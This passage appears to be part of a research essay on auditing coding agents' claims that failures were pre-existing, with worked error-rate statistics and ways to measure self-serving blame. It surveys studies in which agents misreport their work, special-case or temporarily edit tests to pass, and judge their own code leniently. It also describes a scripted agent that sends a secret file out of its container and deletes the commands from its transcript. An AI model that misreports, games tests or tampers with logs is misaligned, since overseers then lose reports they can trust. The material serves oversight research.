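Some automatic judges have only two verdicts. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built one for personal-assistant agents that checks each requirement against the final state of the environment and the log. If it runs out of budget before settling a requirement, it marks it as unmet. That default is reasonable for grading, but an attribution audit that used it would mark an agent's claim as false whenever the old code failed to build.

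An audit that classed defects as inherited by default would excuse the agent for any it had introduced. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) states in advance what evidence each conclusion needs, and its system abstains when the evidence is insufficient, so missing evidence can't be silently treated as a positive result.

If the tests give results on the baseline but none on the finished files, the agent's change may have stopped the tests from starting. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that was repairing pytest and deleted the return value of a function that pytest uses at startup. None of the four selected tests could run. Restoring the return value let them run, and they showed that the bug the agent was supposed to fix was still there. Gao recorded the blocked tests as "unknown" instead of "fail" because their assertions had never run. An audit should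 also mark each blocked test "unknown", but report the startup failure separately as a new failure that the agent caused.

### The audit of the invoice program

The agent claimed that all four failures were pre-existing. The audit treats this as four claims.

| Failing test | First runs | Further runs | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 6 | 0 | The same wrong total on both copies | supported |
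| Date format | 6 | 0 | Always passes on the baseline, always fails on the finished files | contradicted |
| Export | 6 | 9 | The old helper drops a row, and the export passes with a repaired helper | supported for the defect, contradicted for the failure |
| Upload | 6 | up to 26 | The same failure appears on the baseline | supported |

The export requires three further checks, each run three times. The first tests the old helper directly, the second tests the repaired helper, and the third runs the export test on the finished files with the repaired helper. A person or a model has to write the repair, and the overseer still has to confirm what the helper was supposed to do.

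The upload test failed during the session but will probably pass in most of the clean runs, so the audit repeats it on the baseline. At a failure rate of 10%, the old failure first appears after about ten baseline runs on average. In about 5% of audits, it doesn't appear in 29 runs, and the verdict is "undetermined" even though the agent was right that it inherited the failure.

The audit takes at most 59 runs of individual tests, and about 40 on average. Eight of these are part of the two runs of the full suite. If the suite takes ten minutes and each of these tests takes five seconds, the two suite runs take 20 minutes and the remaining runs take about four. Shortening the suite runs would therefore save the most time. *TDAD* (2026) gives coding agents a map of which tests a change puts at risk. An audit could use such a map to choose which tests to run, but it would then miss any new failure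 that the map didn't predict.

None of the four verdicts needs bisection, because one agent made all the changes in one session. If the owner wants to keep the other 63 edits, bisection would find the one that broke the dates in six more runs. The audit doesn't show whether the agent made uploads less reliable, and testing that would take many more runs.

### Finding the claims

The audit starts from the failing tests because an agent's report leaves out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with command logs in 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even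 though it had to name only the types of action and their counts.

A report that listed every action would be as long as the log, so reports have to leave some out. Reports on sessions in which developers later changed or removed the agent's code were only 1.6 percentage points less complete than the others, so an overseer can't use completeness to decide which sessions to audit.

If the report doesn't explain a failing test, the audit can ask the agent. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, agents correctly answered 93.6% of questions about their own sessions, far more than a reader could answer from their reports. The audit could end each session by asking where each remaining failure came from and which test run supports the answer. It should store this answer separately from the original report, since a direct question may prompt the agent to correct a claim it would otherwise have left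 uncorrected.

### Comparing the claims with the log

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built to find unfaithful claims, automatically compares a report with the log. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra to pick out each claim that can be checked against the log, search the log for evidence, and return a judgment with excerpts. Its instructions draw on the researchers' taxonomy of misreporting.

Yang and colleagues compared it with the same model given only the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports, which people had already labeled.

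| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector missed about 13% of the unfaithful claims, and about 9% of its alarms were wrong. One false alarm concerned a claim that installing a package had created a file. The log showed that the file was absent before the installation and that the installation succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because no later command confirmed that the file existed.

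FaithDetector reads the log but doesn't run any code. It can find that a claim goes beyond the evidence, but this doesn't show that the claim is false. If the invoice agent never ran the tax test on the baseline, FaithDetector might flag the agent's claim about that test as unsupported, even though the claim is true. In an audit, FaithDetector could help extract claims and fill in the value "checked", but the verdict should come from the test runs.

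A weaker judge can also be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't settle. On a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67% and a person accepted 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected only 7 that the person accepted. In one unsupported claim, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files. Because of these errors, the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A team should compare its own judge's verdicts with a person's before relying on them.

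Simple rules can catch some mismatches without a model. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) compared final messages with command logs from 18 runs of each of 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Parikh used fixed rules to count the runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did.

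The metered runs cost about two dollars per combination, so a team could repeat the comparison for every new model. But with only 18 runs each, the differences between products are uncertain. The rules also didn't cover claims that a failure was pre-existing.

Reading logs with a stronger model costs more. The judge that Sanayei and colleagues built cost $297.69 for 100 sessions, with an average of 26 requirements per session. It found unmet requirements with an F1 of 0.96. An audit of four claims should need less reading, but coding logs can be much longer than the personal-assistant logs in that test, which had a median of 20 tool calls.

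### Truthgate's separate record

All of these comparisons assume that the log is accurate. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) checked coding agents against a record they couldn't edit. In the main studies, each agent worked in an isolated container, and a program outside it signed a record of every command so that later changes to the record could be detected. After the container stopped, the system copied the files out and ran hidden tests on the copy.

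An earlier pilot shows why an audit has to check the agent's report as well as the record of its actions. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempted 36 tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so no correct solution could pass them all. In nine runs, the model edited the contradictory test and declared the task done. Based only on its actions, all nine were labeled false reports, but the model had openly described the edit each time, and none of the 36 reports hid a failure.

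Ghosh then gave three Claude models programming tasks with tests altered so that no correct solution could pass. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120, by writing code that treated the altered test's input as a special case. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 cheating runs examined, including some from a version of the experiment with a monitoring notice. Before Ghosh asked, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheating runs.

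A language model that read the record identified all 55 cases, while fixed rules applied to the same record identified 27. The rules missed special cases that didn't repeat values from the test. But a model can miss events that a complete record contains. In a later trial, only a network counter outside the container showed that an agent's command had tried to reach the internet.

The record also shows that in three runs, Sonnet changed the impossible assertion so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the original file with its next command. Comparing only the starting and finished files would not reveal these edits. In an attribution audit, a temporary edit like this could turn a baseline failure into a pass, or the reverse, which is another reason to repeat the run independently.

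Ghosh's scoring program made a mistake that an attribution audit could easily repeat. When an agent ran the tests and then displayed a file in one combined command, the program counted the tests as passed if the whole command succeeded. An audit should read each test's result from the test program's output.

In Ghosh's experiments, adding one sentence to the instructions reduced cheating. On 60 of the tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with no added sentence, 6 times when told "This session is recorded", and once when told not to special-case tests. Its success rate on the unaltered tasks hardly changed. Telling an agent that someone will repeat its baseline runs might also discourage careless claims, but Ghosh tested cheating on impossible tasks, not claims about where a defect came from.

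### Keeping the evidence out of the agent's reach

An agent can change the audit's verdict if it can alter the evidence. If the agent's edits reach the saved baseline, its defects appear in both copies and look inherited. Rewriting the date-format test would also hide the regression. If the log omits a failed baseline run, the overseer can't tell whether the agent checked its claim. Ordinary cleanup, a software upgrade or a command that restores old files can cause any of these problems by accident.

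The audit program should therefore keep the snapshots, original tests and log on a system the agent can't write to, and run the tests there. The agent can still read and edit the working copies it needs.

Ghosh demonstrated the risk with scripted agents. One script read a secret file, sent its contents out of the container and then deleted both commands from a transcript it could edit. A simple keyword program, used in place of a judge, found nothing wrong with the edited transcript, but the separate record still contained the commands. The demonstration shows that such tampering is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Sonnet never altered its transcript in 40 runs, though its true rate of doing so could still be as high as 8.8%.

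A signature shows that nobody has changed an entry since the program signed it, but the entry may have been incomplete from the start. The overseer also has to trust the machine that holds the signing keys.

### Requiring a baseline run with every claim

A team could instead reject any claim that a failure is pre-existing unless the agent attaches a baseline run. Yang and colleagues propose a broader requirement that the agent state, with each claim of success, which version it checked, under what conditions, what record supports the claim and what remains unverified. They haven't tested whether this helps the people who read the reports. None of the studies discussed here tests a compulsory baseline run for attribution claims, although several systems enforce something similar.

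*ExecCritic* comes closest to an automatic audit, because the surrounding program, rather than the agent, runs each new test on the starting code. The program rejects any test that passes there, regardless of what the agent reports. The agent can revise a rejected test and resubmit it, up to five attempts in all.

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that ties every approval and test result to an exact version of the code. In one case, someone added a commit after approval, and the system blocked reuse of the old test results. Of the five proposed changes that reached the stage before a test release, three went ahead and two did not. The company had no comparison group, so its experience shows that such a rule is workable but not that it makes reports more accurate.

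Better evidence that enforced checks can improve an agent's work comes from other settings. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), programs blocked actions that broke a policy. An inexpensive model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment found a similar gain. The agents were using tools to complete tasks under set policies, so the size of the gain may not carry over to attribution claims.

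Attaching evidence should also make reports more useful. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, briefly mentioning an event in a report didn't help readers answer questions about it, but adding the supporting evidence raised their accuracy by 18.9 percentage points compared with the brief mention. The researchers chose that evidence knowing the correct answers, so an agent choosing its own might help less.

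An agent can still misstate or overstate good evidence. Gao gave two models tasks in which the record of a test run was either complete or missing. All of the models' 122 verdicts were correct, but only 95 of the 128 responses also got the facts right and claimed no more than the record supported. Sixteen misstated facts, and another eleven claimed too much. Similarly, an agent could correctly report a baseline run of the tax test and also make a false claim about all four tests.

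A required form doesn't guarantee complete answers either. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for requesting human help when something outside their control blocked the task. To use it, agents had to fill in a form with the problem, the evidence and the attempted repairs. The tool cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, but 35.7% of the completed forms only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified.

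It therefore seems safer for the audit program to do the baseline run itself and attach the output. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing reviewers the agent's claims separately from the recorded outputs, and telling them whether a check came from the project's tests or from a script the agent wrote. The audit program can automatically label claims and outputs, as well as the source of each check.

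The program should run this check on every test still failing at the end of an attempt. If it checked only explicit claims, an agent could avoid the check by saying nothing. This would probably add only a modest number of runs, since only about one in seven attempts in FEATUREARC ended on a failing test and would have needed them.

### Testing the audit itself

A faulty audit can approve false claims unnoticed for a long time. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested a collection of programs that determine whether an agent has finished a task, and found 47 checks that passed when what they were supposed to check was missing. All 47 had already passed review. An attribution audit would have the same fault if it treated an empty list of test results as proof that nothing had failed.

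After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the checks, the checks approved none of 209 deliberately damaged results. The researchers then tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks again, and 23.3% of the damaged results were approved. The earlier score was perfect because that test used the same kinds of damage the researchers had used to find and repair the faults.

Someone who didn't write the audit should therefore plant known defects to test it. For the invoice program, these could include an old rounding mistake, a new one that it masks, a flaky test and an edit that stops the tests from starting. The team should count false claims marked "supported" separately from true claims marked "contradicted", and plant new kinds of defect after each round of repairs.

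## How could an overseer show that an agent's blame is self-serving?

The invoice agent made one clearly false claim when it called the date-format failure pre-existing. That mistake favored the agent, but any single mistake must either favor the agent or count against it. To show a pattern, an overseer needs many failures of known origin and has to count how often the agent called its own defects inherited and how often it called inherited defects its own.

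### Two error rates and their difference

The excuse rate is the share of introduced defects that the agent calls inherited. The self-blame rate is the share of inherited defects that it calls introduced. The difference between them is the tilt:

tilt = excuse rate − self-blame rate

A positive tilt means the agent's mistakes favor it. The overseer should count "I don't know" answers separately. Exposed defects should also be counted separately, because "introduced" and "inherited" are each half right for them.

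Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the tilt. Suppose 60 of 100 failures are inherited and 40 are introduced.

| Agent | Introduced, called inherited | Inherited, called introduced | Correct | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "pre-existing" | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 60% | 1 |
| Is wrong 40% of the time about either kind | 16 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 60% | 0 |

Both agents are right 60% of the time, so accuracy doesn't show that only one of them favors itself. Comparing the number of mistakes of each kind would also mislead, because the even-handed agent wrongly blames itself 24 times and wrongly excuses itself 16 times.

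Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) faced the same problem in *Style, Not Self* when they asked each model whether it had written a given piece of code. Two thirds of the samples came from other models, so always answering "no" would have been right 66.7% of the time. They therefore averaged each model's accuracy on its own code with its accuracy on other models' code. The averages ranged from 49% to 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

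A small sample can produce a tilt by chance. If an agent wrongly excuses itself for 15 of 50 introduced defects and wrongly blames itself for 5 of 50 inherited ones, its tilt is 0.30 minus 0.10, or 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35.

To show that an agent's blame is self-serving, an overseer needs to have the same model judge the same failures as someone else's work. The blame is self-serving if the tilt is larger when the work is the agent's own. Even a reliable tilt isn't enough without this comparison. When most failures are old, as in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, always guessing "pre-existing" gives an agent a tilt of 1, but an outsider with no evidence and nothing at stake would make the same guess.

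### Correcting for the audit's mistakes

Outside a planned experiment, the overseer learns which claims were false from an audit, which also makes mistakes. Suppose the audit catches 90% of false claims, clears 85% of true ones, and marks 30% of an agent's claims as false. If t is the true share of false claims, then

0.30 = 0.90 × t + 0.15 × (1 − t)

because the audit also flags 15% of the true claims. Solving for t gives

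t = (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%

Out of 100 claims, the audit would flag 18 of the 20 false ones and 12 of the 80 true ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for language model judges.

The correction works only if the audit's error rates are known and hold for the claims under study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction for a model that judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. The test cases included no pairs of human reviews, and the paper acknowledges that applying the error rates to such pairs was plausible but untested. An audit tested on planted rounding mistakes may likewise do worse on timing bugs. The formula also cannot handle the verdict "undetermined", so the overseer has to leave those claims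 out and report how many there were.

Small test sets make the result very uncertain. If the 85% comes from 34 of 40 true claims, the real figure could plausibly be between 71% and 93%, and the corrected rate of false claims between 2% and 28%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the audit is little better than guessing. An audit that misses most false claims may also report none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case with an automatic judge and concludes that a rate near zero then provides almost no information about the true rate.

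To calculate the tilt, the overseer has to correct the two kinds of claim separately and then regroup the failures by their true origin. Suppose an agent calls 70 failures inherited and 30 introduced. After correction, the overseer finds that 20% of the "inherited" claims and 10% of the "introduced" claims are false.

| True origin | Called inherited | Called introduced | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
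| Introduced | 14 | 27 | 41 | 34% |
| Inherited | 56 | 3 | 59 | 5% |

The tilt is 0.34 − 0.05 = 0.29. Subtracting the shares of false claims, 20% and 10%, would have given only 0.10.

If the audit is equally accurate for two groups of claims, its mistakes make the difference between them look smaller. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by the factor in the denominator, here 0.75. A true difference of 20 percentage points would look like 15.

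An audit that is less accurate for one kind of defect than the other can make an honest agent seem to favor itself. This happens, for example, if flaky tests make true claims of inheritance look false. The overseer should therefore measure the audit's error rates separately for introduced and inherited defects.

### Planting defects of known origin

An experiment can avoid most of this uncertainty by using defects whose origin the overseer already knows. The overseer can easily plant an inherited defect by adding it to the baseline before the session. An introduced defect is harder to plant, because if the overseer added a mistake to the agent's files during the session, the agent could truthfully say it hadn't written it.

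An overseer can let agents work normally, collect the mistakes they make, and copy each mistake into the baseline of a new run. Suppose an agent breaks the date format while adding CSV export. In the new run, the date function is already broken when the agent starts a similar task. The same test fails with the same message in both runs, so the main difference is who wrote the mistake. In each run, the overseer asks the agent where the failure came from and compares the answer with the known origin.

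Alternatively, the overseer can write a false history in which the agent's earlier steps already include the faulty edit, and let the agent continue from there. This gives the overseer more control, but the agent may treat the inserted edit differently from one it generated itself.

The age of a defect can also skew the result, since introduced defects are always newer than inherited ones. An agent that habitually blames the oldest code would have a positive tilt even when judging someone else's session. The overseer can check for this by placing some inherited defects in the last commit before the session and others much earlier.

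*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) shows how easily the effect of an agent's position in a chain can be mistaken for self-interest. Six agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain, and a program inserted a defect at one of the first five steps. When each step belonged to a different company, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the right step in 18.5% of cases if the defect arose at their own company and 63.8% if it arose elsewhere. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the figures were 6.1% and 37.2%.

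Arslan rejected self-interest as the reason the agents seemed to protect their own companies, because accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on the position of the defect, when a single company owned every step. At matching positions, accuracy was nearly the same with one company as with three. The agent at the faulty step blamed an earlier step because it saw the defect in its incoming material.

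Arslan also found that an agent's opinion can mislead the model that audits it. In a software-delivery version of the experiment, a separate model read the agents' reports and decided where the defect had entered. When the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had suggested only wrong origins, the auditor was right in 6.8% of cases. After Arslan deleted only the clause naming the suspected origin, it was right in 54.5%. An overseer should therefore take the correct answers from the planting record, or from a judge that hasn't seen the agent's claim.

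### Showing the same work as the model's own or someone else's

The other experiment keeps the faulty change the same and varies who appears to have written it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and then rate them. In one condition, the patch appeared in a new conversation, presented as the user's. In the others, the model rated the patch right after writing it, or in the next turn of a conversation where it appeared as the model's own earlier answer.

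Khullar and colleagues found that models rated wrong patches more favorably when the patches appeared as the models' own work. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It fell from 0.99 when the models rated patches in a new conversation to 0.92 when they did so in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. In one test with unsafe code, the models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as their own work.

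Telling the model "you wrote this" typically changed ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was also much weaker for patches that another model had written, even when they appeared as the model's own earlier answer. An overseer who only swaps the author's name on a diff could therefore miss a bias that appears in real sessions. These results also suggest that testing an agent by inserting a faulty edit into its history would understate the bias.

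In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical mistakes, mostly in mathematical solutions, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own answer. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct many of the mistakes they left in their own answers.

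Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of blame in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They wrote 200 records of failed tasks that could plausibly be blamed on either the agent or something outside its control, such as vague instructions. Each model tested read every record twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own failure and once as an outside auditor, and chose between the two causes each time.

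In the 100 records involving two agents, GPT-5.1 blamed outside causes 55 times as the agent and 35 times as the auditor. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 61 times as the agent and 38 times as the auditor. The role changed the models' answers, but the records can't be used to determine which answers were wrong because they were deliberately ambiguous.

In 94 of 100 records where a person had given the instructions, GPT-5.1 chose the agent as the cause in both roles. A model can therefore shift blame away from itself in one setting and assign itself nearly all of the blame in another.

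None of these studies measured how often a coding agent calls its own defects inherited, or inherited defects its own. A positive tilt is plausible in coding agents, but these results don't establish it or its size. An overseer could combine the two experiments by showing a model both introduced and inherited defects, once in the session that produced the work and once in a new conversation that presents the work as someone else's. If the tilt is 0.20 in the original session and 0.08 in the new conversation, the 0.12 difference depends on whose work it appears to be.

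### Leniency without a label

Some models judge their own code more leniently even when nothing identifies the author. Cuadron and Gupta removed identifying details from the code that ten models reviewed. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong implementations. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

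The GPT models also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so they were more lenient toward their own code whether it was right or wrong. A likely explanation is that a model misreads a request the same way when writing and when reviewing, so its own mistake looks like what the user wanted. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports this, finding that models wrongly favored their own answers mainly on tasks they did poorly. It is less likely that the models recognized their own code and favored it for that reason, since Barkhordar and Thapa found that models could barely identify their own code, although they tested older models.

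However, in a post about their experiments, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar and colleagues report little leniency toward a model's own code once they removed every sign of who wrote it. Guey and Bougault (2026) found similar results for four models revising text in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. The studies used different tasks and models, so an overseer should test the agent it uses.

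Reviewing in a fresh conversation may matter more than using a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and found no significant difference between a review by the same model in a new session and one by a strong model from another developer. But the two reviewers found partly different errors. Together, one review of each kind found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model.

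### What could cause the tilt

Skipped checks, lost memory, training and an intent to mislead could all produce the same false claim. An overseer can try to tell these causes apart by changing one condition at a time.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped the checks | Give it the baseline results before it reports | The tilt disappears |
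| It has no memory of earlier sessions | Give it the records of those sessions | It stops calling its own earlier defects inherited |
| Training rewarded reports that look finished | Ask about the failure when the answer can't affect whether the task counts as finished | The tilt shrinks |
| It intends to mislead | Vary whether it expects an audit, with the same evidence available | The tilt grows when it expects no audit |

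Agents often skip checks, as the rarity of baseline runs in FEATUREARC showed. Lack of time is probably not the main reason. In 26% of failed steps in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents named a failing check or missing feature and then stopped, with a median of 66 minutes left.

More effort can help a reviewer reject wrong patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review 55 wrong patches at different effort settings. The model accepted 67% of them at low effort and 45% at high effort, although for 32 of the patches, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. But a skipped check explains only why an agent had to guess where a defect came from, not why it would guess "inherited" more often for its own work than for someone else's.

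An overseer can ask the agent about the same defect in the original session and in a new one. In the new session, the agent may have forgotten writing the date function and call its defect inherited, but it may also examine the function more critically. Calling the defect inherited more often in the new session would point to lost memory, while doing so more often in the original session would point to leniency toward work the agent can see there.

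An agent can learn leniency from training without intending to deceive anyone. Tsui found that common training data for models without extended reasoning contained almost no examples of a model correcting itself. Training on 5,306 such examples reduced the gap between how often the model corrected the user's mistakes and how often it corrected its own by 76%. If training also rewards an agent for reports that look finished, the agent may learn to explain failures away, whoever caused them. It would then make excuses as often when finishing someone else's work as when finishing its own.

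Intent to mislead needs the strongest evidence. If an agent saw the date-format test pass on the baseline and still reported the failure as pre-existing, that would suggest intent. But the agent might have misread the output, so the overseer would have to repeat the case many times and check whether the false claim becomes more common when the agent expects nobody to look. Warning an agent about an audit can also make it more careful, as it may have done in Ghosh's experiments, so the runs with and without a warning need the same baseline results. Khullar and colleagues caution that models can go easy on themselves without scheming, so leniency alone is not decisive evidence of scheming.

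### When audit scores become training rewards

A developer could use the audit's verdicts to train agents to make better claims, but the wrong penalties would teach agents to blame themselves for everything. Suppose a false excuse costs the agent a points and false self-blame costs b points, and the agent believes that a defect is inherited with probability p. Calling it inherited costs (1 − p) × a on average, and calling it introduced costs p × b. Calling it inherited is therefore the better choice only if

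p > a / (a + b)

If the penalties for a false excuse and for false self-blame are equal, the agent should call a defect inherited whenever that is more likely than not. If the penalty for a false excuse is four times as large, the agent should be more than 80% sure the defect was inherited before saying so. If false self-blame carries no penalty, the agent does best by accepting the blame every time.

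Too much self-blame also does damage. An agent that wrongly blamed its export for the tax failure might remove working code, while customers kept receiving invoices with the wrong tax. The developer should penalize the agent for wrongly blaming either itself or the inherited code, and let it answer "I don't know" for a small penalty. Rewarding a tilt of zero would work less well, because an agent could achieve that by tossing a coin for each failure.

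Li and colleagues give some evidence that rewarding correct attribution can reduce self-serving blame. They trained a small model on tasks where they knew whether a failure came from missing information or from the agent's own reasoning. In 5.4% of cases involving questions about financial reports, the trained model blamed outside causes when speaking as the agent but not otherwise. Without the reward for correct attribution, it did so in 16.8% of cases.

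The trained model still changed its answer with its role in 12.4% of cases, including 7.0% in which it blamed itself as the agent and outside causes as the auditor. It identified the right cause 71.2% of the time. Li and colleagues also warn that simply making a model argue against itself can lead to "groundless self-blame".

Training on an audit would also reward agents for exploiting the audit's mistakes. If the audit tended to classify doubtful defects as inherited, agents might learn to leave failures that are hard to reproduce. Training would also change the agents' claims, so the audit's old error rates might no longer apply, and corrections based on them would then be wrong. The developer should keep a separate set of planted defects out of training and use it after each round to remeasure the audit's error rates and how far the agent's blame tilts in its own favor.
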